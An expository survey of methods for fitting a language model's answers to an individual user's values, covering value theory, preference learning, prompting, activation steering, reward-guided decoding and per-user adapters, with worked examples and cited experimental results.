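# Adapting a language model to each user's values: inference-time personalisation, fine-tuning and the data saved by value priors

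## Individual values, preference data and the two ways to adapt a model

Personalised alignment means fitting a language model's answers to what a particular user holds important, whereas ordinary alignment trains a single pattern of behaviour for everybody. A developer can leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and supply something at the time of use that changes what it writes, or train weights on that user's data. Either way, the system has to learn what the user values, usually from very little evidence. Most experiments use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, simulated users, or language models as judges, which limits how far their results carry over to real people using large commercial systems.

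The same question can call for different advice depending on the user's values. Suppose a woman has the best job offer of her career, in a city a day's travel away, and her father has just fallen ill. She asks a chatbot what she should weigh most heavily. If she puts caring for her family before nearly everything else, the chatbot should start with her father, and consider whether the employer can wait and who would be with him. If she puts achievement and independence first, it should start with the offer and work out how to arrange his care from a distance.

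Developers usually train on judgements pooled from many people. Suppose 70 raters in 100 prefer the answer that leans towards staying. A model trained on the pool learns to lean that way whoever asks, and the other 30 get advice built on priorities they do not share. Collecting more judgements does not help them, since another thousand raters from the same population would only pin down the 70-to-30 split more precisely. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the pooled preference as the average of the personal ones:

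π_s(y | c) = E_u[π_p(y | u, c)]

Here y is a response, c the context and u a user. Averaging over u removes the only variable that distinguishes the two answers.

Real ratings show this kind of loss. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. In the US sample, even the most widely chosen model had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant saw it beside three others picked at random, so whichever model a developer chose, most people would have preferred another. When a panel of white participants chose the model, non-white participants were worse off than under a representative panel, although the average over the whole population looked better. It is unclear how much of this comes from values. Formatting and refusals also affected the ratings, but explained only about 6% of the variance.

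Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, estimate how often people bring such dilemmas to a chatbot. They used a language model to sort 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The model classed 92 of them (about 1%) as requests for personal advice, and in 23 of those (a quarter) it found a conflict between two central values.

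### Values and preferences

Here, a preference is a choice of one response over another in a particular case. A value is a lasting priority, such as security or independence, that guides a person's choices across situations. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) repeat the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1994 definition of values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". The woman with the job offer may prefer a blunt answer in the morning and a gentle one at midnight, but her regard for her family does not change with the time of day.

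People may also choose a response for reasons other than their values, such as its brevity. And what they call important in the abstract can differ from what they reward in practice. Participants in PRISM rated how much they cared about attributes such as creativity and factuality before they talked to any model, and those ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. A value profile (a record of how much each of a set of values matters to one person, in numbers or words) may therefore predict choices poorly. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that such a profile is useful because it carries over to situations in which the person has never made a choice.

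Most value profiles in this literature rest on Schwartz's theory. The 1992 version had ten values. In 2012 Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, revised it, and the refined theory has 19 narrower ones:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | dependability towards one's own circle, caring for one's own circle, tolerance, concern for all people, protection of nature |
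| Conservation | not upsetting others, obeying rules, tradition, security of society, personal security |
| Self-enhancement | power over resources, power over people, achievement |
| Openness to change | stimulation, freedom of action, freedom of thought |
| On a border between groups | humility, face (one's public image), hedonism |

The values form a circle, each blending into the next. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a person can pursue stimulation and hedonism in the same act. Compatibility falls with distance around the circle, and values on opposite sides conflict, as stimulation does with security. Self-enhancement sits opposite self-transcendence, which is why achievement and caring conflict in the job example. Because of these conflicts, no answer can express all 19 values strongly. The circle also means that one answer from a user gives evidence about more than one value,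 because someone who ranks tradition high tends to rank its neighbours high and stimulation low. This is a tendency across populations, and individuals depart from it.

Researchers usually measure a person's values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each value, and each item describes a person in one sentence. One item, quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz (2021) reports in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that nine in ten respondents finish within four to eight minutes. Although this is short for a survey, it is a long time for someone who has just opened a chatbot to spend answering questions.

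The scorer averages the three ratings for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all items. Say a woman's overall average is 4.5 and she rates the three caring items 6, 6 and 5. Her mean for caring is 5.67, so her centred score is +1.17. Someone who gives lower ratings overall, with an average of 3.5 and a caring mean of 4.67, gets the same score. Centring removes the effect of some people's habit of agreeing with everything, while keeping the order of a person's priorities and the gaps between them. It also hides any real difference between someone who cares intensely about many things and someone who cares mildly about all of them. GESIS, a German social-science institute, recommends the same step for a 21-item version.

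Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers to the questionnaire from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* that it also measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants. But the questionnaire has only three items per value, which makes some scores unreliable. Schwartz puts the average reliability at 0.72, where 1 is perfect, and the lowest for any value at 0.48. The tests also support comparing the order of values across cultures better than comparing raw averages, so guessing a user's values from a country's mean calls for caution.

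### Learning from comparisons

Few users fill in questionnaires, and most alignment data are comparisons, in which a user judges one response to be better than another. A comparison is quick to make and requires no theory of values, but it provides at most one bit of information.

To turn comparisons into scores, researchers use a formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a score r and sets

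P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the user picks A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. We can use the same formula to calculate the error from pooling. If each of the 70 family-minded raters has a gap of 2 in favour of staying, they choose that answer 88% of the time. If the other 30 have the same gap in the opposite direction, they choose it 12% of the time. Together, the 100 raters choose staying 65% of the time, which corresponds to a single gap of 0.63. A model fitted to the pooled data therefore predicts 65% for every user, although each user's actual rate is either 88% or 12%.

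A reward model is a network that produces such scores for responses that were not in its training data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one by taking a language model, adding an output that returns a single number, and training it to score the summary a person preferred above the one they rejected. The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. They then trained a second copy of the language model to write summaries with high scores, with a penalty for diverging too far from its starting point. The penalty matters because a reward model's scores are reliable only on text similar to its training data.

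Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen reference copy. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The constant β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference copy.

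Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model would require storing 8 billion numbers for each user. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires far fewer. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, under 1% as many. The trained pair is called an adapter, and a developer can load, swap or delete it without changing the base model. Developers often use DPO as the training objective and LoRA to store the resulting changes.

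### The two approaches and the ground between them

Inference-time personalisation adapts a model's behaviour to a user without changing the model's weights. The developer can describe the user's values in the prompt, add a vector to the model's activations (activation steering), or choose each token by the model's probability plus a weighted reward score (reward-guided decoding). Per-user fine-tuning trains weights, usually those of a small adapter, on one user's data.

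*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes in training-time personalisation models that developers train once to follow whatever preferences a user writes into the prompt. Under the definition above, these models belong with the inference-time methods, because none of their weights change when a new user arrives.

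Two methods fall between these approaches. The first trains a model or adapter for a group. Xie and colleagues point out that one person's interactions are often too few for meaningful learning, and people with similar preferences can share their data. This assumes that the group's members agree, which can become stereotyping when the group is demographic. The second method trains an adapter for each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one for each of the 19 Schwartz values, using about 137 pairs of contrasting responses per adapter, all written by language models. They use the user's profile only to choose which adapters to load, so the method involves training but needs no comparisons from the user.

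### Starting with no data

A new user has supplied no preference data, which researchers call a cold start. A system that answers her still assumes something about her, even if only that she resembles the average rater.

A prior makes the assumption explicit as a probability distribution over a user's values, set before any of that user's data are seen. For the woman with the job offer, a prior drawn from surveys might give most of the probability to profiles that rank caring above achievement, and some to profiles that reverse the order. If she then picks two responses that favour the career, probability shifts towards the profiles that better predict those picks. The updated distribution, called the posterior, becomes the prior for her next answer. An informative prior concentrates probability on plausible profiles, while a broad prior spreads it over nearly all of them. The choice between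 them matters a great deal when she has given only two or three answers, but hardly at all once she has given enough. An informative prior that is wrong about her takes more answers to correct than a broad one.

### Recurring data and measures

Three bodies of data come up again and again.

PRISM has the advantage of linking ratings to individual, pseudonymous people. Its participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations, some on topics they chose and others on their values or local controversies. They rated replies from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. Each person rated about 46 replies on average, which realistically reflects how little a system may know about one user. The participants all spoke English and skewed White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues told the models to limit replies to 50 words.

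The Reddit TL;DR dataset is older and narrower. It holds the 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues released, and it remains a standard benchmark. For instance, the DPO experiments in *From r to Q* (2024) used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Preferences between summaries are very different from values, so success on this dataset shows little more than that a method can learn from comparisons.

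Since 1981, World Values Survey researchers have asked national samples around the world about family, work, religion and politics. The survey contains no conversations with language models, but it serves here as a source of priors because it records which combinations of values occur and where.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of a user's held-out comparisons that the model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 50%. A perfect score is usually out of reach because human judgement is noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that even the researchers who had set the criteria for a good summary agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The relevant ceiling for a personal model is instead how often the user would repeat her own choices, and measuring it requires asking her the same questions twice.

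Win rate is the share of cases in which a judge prefers one system's response to a baseline's. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred summaries from the smaller feedback-trained model to the human-written references 61% of the time. A win rate means little without its baseline, and it can reward the wrong qualities, such as length. Correcting for length in the same study reduced the model's advantage by about 5 percentage points. In personalisation research, the judge is often a language model told to play the user. Xie and colleagues call the results simulations of user satisfaction, and a high score may partly reflect how the judge portrays such a person.

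Rank correlation compares the order of a user's values with the order of the values that a response expresses. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. If a user ranks caring, security, freedom of action and achievement in that order, and a response swaps the middle two, the correlation is 0.8. Poole and Jahanbakhsh obtain the response's ranking from a language model that rates each response from 1 to 6 on every value, and they compute the correlation only over values relevant to the question. Over 3,060 paired ratings, the model's scores correlated at 0.48 with those of human readers, which is moderate agreement on a task where people also disagree. Rank correlation does not reflect the size of the gaps between values, and a response can closely match a user's ranking without being one the user would have picked.

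## Adapting a frozen model through its prompt, its activations or its decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a set of internal numbers called activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and decoding picks one of those tokens. Without changing the model's weights, a developer can change the prompt, the activations or how decoding picks a token.

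### Writing the user's values into the prompt

Changing the prompt is easiest because it requires no access to the model's internals and works with commercial models too. The simplest version includes the user's whole value profile in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sort a user's 19 centred value scores into five bands, from "strongly prioritize" for scores above 1.0, through "near average" for scores between −0.5 and 0.5, to "much lower priority" for scores of −1.0 or less. The prompt lists and defines the values in each band, and tells the model to give advice consistent with the profile without naming the values.

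Most of this is beside the point for any single question. The woman with the job offer and the sick father gains nothing from a line about protection of nature, and the model still has to work out which of the 19 values her question touches. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also built a prompt that settles this beforehand. A language model acting as a classifier gives each value a relevance r of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question, and the system multiplies it by the user's score u:

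s = u × r

The two values with the highest s go into the prompt. The woman's scores might be as follows, where self-direction combines freedom of thought and freedom of action.

| Value | User's score u | Relevance r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Security | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Self-direction is her highest priority overall, but it is only partly relevant here, so caring ranks above it. The prompt lists both as values she holds strongly and achievement as a lower priority. Achievement is included because a separate step selects up to two relevant values on which the user scores below her own average. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that step, the rank correlation between users' profiles and the responses fell from 0.363 to 0.295, over about 10,000 responses per condition. If every value gets a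 relevance of 0, as should happen when someone asks to convert miles to kilometres, the model answers without personalisation.

The system uses her scores only to choose which values to mention in the prompt. Her 0.9 for caring becomes "STRONGLY values", and a 0.1 would produce the same wording if no other value scored higher. The full-profile prompt describes her as only moderately prioritising caring and her −0.4 for achievement as near average. Any comparison between the two prompts is therefore partly a comparison of how emphatic their wording is.

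Errors in the relevance labels do more damage. A value with a relevance of 0 scores zero however much the user cares about it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use one classifier for everybody, and they acknowledge that the same situation can raise different values for different people. A father's illness may be a matter of religious duty to one daughter and not to another. The formula also ranks irrelevant values, which score zero, above any relevant value that the user ranks below her average. If only one value has a positive score, the second slot would go to an irrelevant value unless the developer excludes zeros.

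### Past choices as demonstrations

A profile requires a questionnaire, whereas many users already have a history of conversations. The developer can paste some of that history into the prompt as demonstrations and leave the model to work out the pattern. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fints*, write the general form as

y = M(q ‖ φ(D_u))

Here M is the model, q the question and D_u the user's data. The function φ selects or condenses part of that data, and ‖ joins two texts end to end.

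The simplest φ keeps all of a user's comparisons. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) tested this on PRISM as a baseline in *EXACT*. They sampled ten users at a time, with about 20 comparisons each, and put four-fifths of each user's comparisons in the prompt. For the remaining fifth, they checked whether the model gave the higher probability to the response the user had preferred. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 55% and 59% right, slightly better than guessing.

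Longer histories can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so many systems use retrieval, which searches the history for the items closest to the new question and inserts only those. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a headline-writing benchmark in which the median user has 143 past articles with headlines, and puts only three of them into the prompt. A system can also condense the history into a short written summary of the user.

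However many examples fit in the prompt, they rarely show why the user made each choice. If the woman picked five answers that put family first, and all five were also gently worded, the model could conclude either that she values family or that she likes a gentle tone. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this ambiguity in *Deep Value Benchmark*.

Ashkinaze and colleagues showed models a series of choices by an imaginary user in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. They then swapped the surface features and asked whether the user would next pick an agent that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. Five of the values came from Schwartz's theory, and six were moral duties from the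 philosopher W. D. Ross. For the surface features, they kept 20 contrasts that human raters considered shallow and on which neither side seemed better.

Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the models followed the value 30% of the time and the surface feature 70%. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the value most often, at 40%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 was 24%. More examples did not help, as the rate was 31% with five and 30% with 20 or 40. Size did not help either, since the larger model did worse in three of the five pairs from the same family. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because the written reasoning focused on the surface features. An explicit instruction to go by the value raised the rate only to 33%. The rate also varied by value and was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

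These figures are not error rates, because both cues fitted the earlier choices perfectly and nothing in the examples made the value the right answer. A rate of 50% would mean only that a model favoured neither cue. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case, since values and surface features in a real history sometimes point to different choices. In their human checks, participants predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of cases, but they had already read which value the user preferred, so the result doesn't show what people would infer from the same examples.

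The 33% under explicit instruction is harder to explain away, because the task there was unambiguous. Models did well when the prompt stated the value and they only had to match it to an option. The weak step therefore seems to be inferring a value from choices, which models don't need to do when the prompt states the value. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may infer values better.

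Retrieval could make the problem worse. The past questions most similar to a new one are likely to resemble each other in both wording and subject, so the few included in the prompt may not let the model distinguish the value from the surface feature. A developer who wants the model to pick up the value would do better to choose examples that reflect the same value but differ in every other way.

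### Turning choices into words

EXACT translates a user's choices into words before they reach the prompt. Yu and colleagues call it a decoding-time method, but the prompt is the only thing it changes. They start from a list of 42 attributes, which cover style, tone and expertise (concise, empathetic, analytic) and also include some values (principled, utilitarian). For each past comparison, the system looks for the three attributes that best separate the response the user preferred from the one she rejected:

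maximise log π(y_w | x, A) − log π(y_l | x, A)

Here x is the question, A the set of attributes added to it, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Trying every set of three attributes would take 11,480 evaluations. The system instead adds the best single attribute, then the one that works best with it, then a third, which takes 123 evaluations. For a new question, the system finds the most similar past question and copies that question's three attributes into the prompt.

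With about 20 comparisons per user, EXACT predicted roughly 66% of held-out PRISM choices with each of three models, compared with 55% to 59% when the same models used the pasted history. Its lead was smaller on the Reddit summaries, where a reward model trained for each user did slightly better with one model, Qwen 2.5. Yu and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whole responses, giving it each user's past choices. It chose EXACT's response over the unadapted model's in 72% to 78% of cases. With Qwen, the figure was 72% for EXACT and 71% for the trained reward model, a gap too small to mean anything with ten users and 15 questions each.

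Yu and colleagues favour retrieval because one user's preferences can shift with the topic. One person in their data preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe and flowing prose for last-minute revision tips, and a single list of attributes would have to compromise between the two. They also found that using one fixed set of attributes per user lowered accuracy with all three models, so retrieval does help. But the lasagne example concerns style, so the person's values may not have changed, and it rests on one comparison per topic, which could be noise.

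The method itself relies on equally little evidence. It fits three attributes to one comparison, so they can easily reflect chance features of that pair. For one user whom Yu and colleagues examined closely, the attributes used for all ten test questions came from just two past questions.

### Adding vectors to the activations

Suppose a model processes the woman's dilemma twice, followed once by a response that puts her father first and once by a response that puts the career first. The activations at any given layer differ between the two runs. Part of the difference reflects the value, but the responses also differ in wording and much else, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh use many pairs for each value, in shorter versions of the ones that trained their adapters. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences at each layer mainly lie. That direction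 is the steering vector for the value at that layer.

When the model answers a question, the system adds the vector to the layer's activations at every token:

h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations, v for the vector and α for the strength of the push. The user supplies only a profile, and the selection rule above uses it to choose two vectors. The technique assumes that a model represents a trait such as caring as a roughly linear direction in its activations, and that moving further along it produces more of the trait. Du and colleagues call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis.

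Developers find the layer and strength by testing different settings. Du and colleagues recommend using one layer between 40% and 60% of the way through the model and searching over strengths, stopping before the model's text becomes less probable. Poole and Jahanbakhsh searched for the setting that scored best on value expression and logical quality, weighted equally. For Llama 3.1 8B, they chose layers 15 to 20 for one vector and layers 16 to 21 for the other, so five layers received both.

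They stopped at two because further vectors tended to dilute the effect of each one and made the text less stable. Geometry suggests why. If four vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, adding all of them at full strength moves the activations twice as far as adding one, and a model pushed far from its usual activations writes less coherently. Scaling the total back to length 1 halves the push towards each value.

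Conflicting values are harder to combine, because their vectors may partly point in opposite directions. If the cosine between the vectors for caring and achievement is −0.5, adding both leaves each with half the effect it would have alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh mention such cancellation as a possibility. A push towards caring also moves the response towards neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, so two vectors can affect more than two values.

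The formula gives both vectors the same α, so, like the prompt, it doesn't account for how strongly the user holds each value. The vectors also depend on the pairs, which language models wrote. The vector for tradition therefore captures what a language model produces when told to express tradition, which may be quite different from what tradition means to a particular user.

Fints builds its vectors from the user's own history rather than from named values. Du and colleagues run the model on a past question together with relevant items from that user's history, run it again with items from randomly chosen other people, and take the difference between the two sets of activations. They do this separately for the two main parts of a layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself. The system stores a vector for each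 past interaction and answers a new question by blending the vectors according to how similar each past question is to the new one. Fints was designed for users with fewer than ten interactions and for people whose interests change quickly.

The user provides no ratings or comparisons for this, though the developer must also hold other users' data. The drawback for values is that the subtraction removes whatever the user has in common with other people. If the user and most others rank caring high, the vector may contain little of it, even when caring should decide the question. Like all steering, Fints requires a model whose activations the developer can read and change, which rules out most commercial models.

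### Rewarding tokens during decoding

Reward-guided decoding leaves the model's computation alone and changes only the choice of token. A reward model scores how well each candidate would suit the user, and the system picks the token with the highest total:

score = log-probability + λ × reward

Suppose the model has written "The first thing to weigh is your", and the two most likely next words are "career", with a log-probability of −0.5, and "father", with −1.2. For a user who puts caring first, the rewards might be 0.1 and 0.6. At λ = 1 the totals are −0.4 and −0.6, so the system writes "career". At λ = 2 they are −0.3 and 0.0, so it writes "father". The order changes at λ = 1.4. The model alone makes "career" about twice as likely as "father", and at λ = 2 the reward multiplies the odds of "father" over "career" by 2.7, which is enough to reverse the order.

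*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) used a score of this kind to make a 7-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful without reinforcement learning. At each step it scored only the ten most likely tokens, which kept the choice among plausible words. Raising the number to 40 made little difference. With λ at 1.5, the average reward was about 20% higher than with ordinary decoding. That figure overstates the improvement, because the same reward model both guided the decoding and scored the results. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated the guided responses at least as good as those from ordinary decoding in 64% of cases.

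Responses stayed about as coherent as before when the reward weight λ was 0.5 or 1, but they became less coherent at higher weights, and beyond a certain weight even the average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term gains. Their reward model was trained on complete responses, but during decoding it has to score unfinished sentences, and a token that scores well at that point can commit the language model to a worse answer.

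The reward in ARGS is also the same for everybody. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, make it personal by splitting it in two:

R = w · φ

The features φ describe a candidate token in its context and are the same for all users. The weights w give how much each feature matters to one user. Suppose there are two features, roughly care and achievement, with "father" at (0.6, 0.1) and "career" at (0.1, 0.8). A user with weights (1, 0) gives "father" a reward of 0.6 and "career" 0.1, as in the example above. A user with weights (0, 1) gives them 0.1 and 0.8 respectively. One reward model can therefore serve all users. PAD learns its actual features in training, and they need not correspond to any named value.

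PAD also has a way to score unfinished sentences. DPO's score for a whole response is built from log-probabilities, which add up token by token, so PAD splits the score into one reward per token. In training, Chen and colleagues first hold w fixed while the reward model learns general features, then freeze those features and train a small output layer to turn a description of a preference into weights.

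A new user supplies only such a description, for example a wish for concise answers at an expert level. Chen and colleagues report that PAD also worked for preferences absent from its training data. They prove a bound on how much worse it can do on such preferences. The bound grows with the distance between the new user's weights and the nearest weights from training, so the guarantee is weakest for people unlike anyone in the training data. PAD also relies on users describing their preferences accurately, and the PRISM ratings give some reason to doubt that they do.

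*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward model. It runs one model under two prompts, each describing a different preference. The model drafts a few tokens under one prompt and checks them under the other. If a token has a probability of 0.4 under the drafting prompt and 0.1 under the checking prompt, the model keeps it with a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. It always keeps a token that is at least as likely under the checking prompt as under the drafting prompt. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from those that are more likely under the checking prompt, and the prompts swap roles for the next few tokens.

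Persona-judge combines the preferences only by swapping the drafting and checking roles. Zhang and colleagues prove that the output tokens follow the checking prompt's probabilities exactly, so with fixed roles the drafting preference would have no effect on the output probabilities. They tested nine models on two sets of questions, with a GPT model as judge. It chose Persona-judge's answers over those from an ordinary prompt containing the same preferences in 47% to 92% of cases, depending on the model and the preference. Users again only have to state what they want, but the result depends on how well the base model can already recognise a preference from its description.

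### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N selection samples N complete answers, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. It avoids scoring partial answers and doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it must generate N answers for every one that the user sees.

Ma and colleagues measured how much a perfect selector could improve results. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write up to 64 candidates for tasks where the user's own text was available for comparison, such as headlines, paraphrased tweets and answers to personal questions. They scored candidates with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that a candidate shares, in the same order, with the user's text. When they selected the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score, that score kept rising as the number of candidates increased to 64.

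General-purpose reward models did far worse as selectors. On short texts, their selections stopped improving by 16 candidates, and on long answers they never beat a single sample. With 64 candidates, the best of four reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. These models received the user's profile, but their training had rewarded general quality. When the candidates are all fluent and relevant, adding more gives such a model more chances to pick an answer that is good in general but wrong for this user.

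Ma and colleagues conclude that the frozen model can already write well-personalised answers and that the difficulty is finding them. The rising curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the highest score among 64 random draws tends to be more than two standard deviations above the average even when the differences don't matter to the user. The same candidate scored highest on both ROUGE-L and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, in only 12% to 37% of cases.

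Ma and colleagues' own selector gives firmer support. It is a small network with 2.8 million parameters, while most of the reward models it was compared with have about 8 billion. The generator has already processed the question, the user's profile and the answer, so the selector uses the final-layer activations at the last token of each, instead of the text, to compute a single score. Ma and colleagues trained it on 64 candidates per question, each labelled with its overlap with the user's own text. It beat all four general reward models on every dataset, including under BLEU, which was not used in its training. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same candidates did better, and a 30-million-parameter version of the selector achieved between 45% and 94% of that model's gain.

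The selector can also guide decoding. When the generator is uncertain about the next token, the system increases the probability of tokens that would raise the predicted score. On two of the three kinds of task, one answer written this way was about as good as the best of two to four ordinary ones.

The user supplies only a history, without comparisons, ratings or weights of her own. Scores generally rose with the length of the history, though in headline writing they fell for users with 100 or more past items. However, the selector has learned to recognise the answer closest to what the user would have written. That is a sensible target for a headline in someone's own style but a doubtful one for advice, since the woman with the job offer is not asking for the answer she would have written herself. Ma and colleagues leave a study with human readers for later.

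Selection is also limited to what the frozen model writes. Suppose a user puts achievement first, and 5% of the model's answers to the dilemma lead with the career. A pool of 16 answers will contain at least one of these 56% of the time, and a pool of 64 will 96% of the time. If only one answer in 10,000 leads with the career, fewer than 1% of pools of 64 will contain one, so the developer has to change what the model writes before selection can help.

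## Training weights for a user, a group or a value

When a frozen model almost never writes the kind of answer a user needs, a developer can train weights that make such answers common. The developer can train these weights for one person, or train them on many people's data and adapt only a small part to each user. In general, training more weights specifically for a user requires more data from that user.

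### One adapter per user

The most personalised option is to train a separate adapter for each user. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this One PEFT Per User (OPPU) in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.

OPPU has two stages. Tan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B on a task, such as tagging films or writing headlines, with data from people outside the test group. They then froze the model and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each test user's history. The loss is the negative log-probability of what the user wrote or chose, so nobody has to compare responses. If the history is only plain text, such as old tweets, the adapter learns to predict the next token. To add a new user, the developer must run the second stage on her history.

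The test users were the 100 people with the longest histories for each task. They averaged 56 past items in film tagging and 960 in product ratings, so the results apply to users with far more data than most. In film tagging, the adapters raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. Putting four relevant past items in the prompt instead gave 62.2%, and combining the two methods gave 64.5%. In headline writing, the adapters raised ROUGE-L only from 0.167 to 0.171.

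Adapters had a clearer advantage when a user's history did not resemble the new question. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 items in each history that were least similar to the question. When the task was to pick which paper an author had cited, retrieval's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, below the unpersonalised model, while the adapters stayed at 68.3%. This matters for values, which should carry over to unfamiliar situations. However, each user's data covered only one kind of task, so the experiment doesn't test whether an adapter trained on someone's career questions would help with a question about a sick parent.

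### Why a few dozen comparisons are too few

A developer who has comparisons instead of a written history can keep the same arrangement and train each adapter with DPO, but the comparisons provide little data for the number of weights being trained. Thirty comparisons supply at most 30 bits, while a rank-8 adapter on two attention matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) weights, or about 4.2 million.

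For small changes to the weights, the gap between the two responses' scores in comparison i is roughly

gap_i ≈ starting gap_i + g_i · θ

Here θ stands for the adapter's weights and g_i for how strongly each weight affects that gap. Thirty such equations with 4.2 million unknowns almost always have solutions, whatever the user chose, so the adapter could fit 30 coin flips as perfectly as the woman's 30 choices. Countless settings of the weights fit her choices but give different predictions for the next one.

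Training also makes the adapter overconfident. The Bradley-Terry loss falls from 0.13 to 0.007 as the gap in favour of the user's choice grows from 2 to 5, so training keeps widening gaps that already have the right sign. If four of the woman's 30 choices were slips, the adapter eventually learns them with nearly the same certainty as the rest.

The number of weights alone doesn't determine how badly an adapter will generalise, because training starts from a capable model and tends to find some solutions before others. But the solutions it finds first may rely on response length or tone, which often can't be distinguished from values in a short history.

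Regularisation limits how far the weights can move. One common form adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = comparison loss + λ‖θ_u − θ_0‖²

θ_u are the user's weights, θ_0 the starting weights, and λ the strength of the penalty. With few comparisons, the penalty keeps the user's model close to its starting point, and with many the comparisons outweigh it. Stopping early has a similar effect. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on personal reward models, gives its per-user fine-tuning baseline only three optimisation steps on each user's past pairs.

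Either way, a user with little data gets something close to the starting model, so a developer can help her by training a better starting point on other people's data. In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in film tagging. With Llama 3 8B, adapters trained on one user alone got 21.2% right, against 53.7% for a single adapter trained on everyone else. Training on everyone else first and then on the user reached 62.7%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the user-only adapters beat the pooled one, 48.5% to 42.9%, but the combination was again best, at 56.7%. Some of the user-only errors may have occurred because a short history was too little data to learn the task or the answer format, rather than because the adapter misjudged the user's preferences.

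The adapters also seem to overlap. Tan and colleagues compared the OPPU adapters of 100 users and found cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. A common starting point could explain part of this, but the similarity suggests that each adapter uses some of its user's data to learn what the others also learn.

### Training fewer numbers per user

PerFit keeps the shared first stage and makes the personal stage smaller. Liu and colleagues first ran Llama 2 7B on each user's questions with and without relevant items from that user's history, and took the average difference in activations. On five of six tasks, four or fewer directions out of 4,096 accounted for 80% of the variation in these differences. Much of that variation was a shift common to all users, with individual shifts added to it. Because the common shift counts towards the 80%, it may take more directions to capture the differences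 between users.

PerFit therefore trains a small change to the activations and leaves the model's weight matrices alone:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R picks out a few directions in the activations h. Rh is the current position of h along those directions, and Wh + b is the better position learned in training. The formula moves h by the difference, along those directions only. Activation steering also adds a vector to h, but here the vector is learned from the user's data and varies with h.

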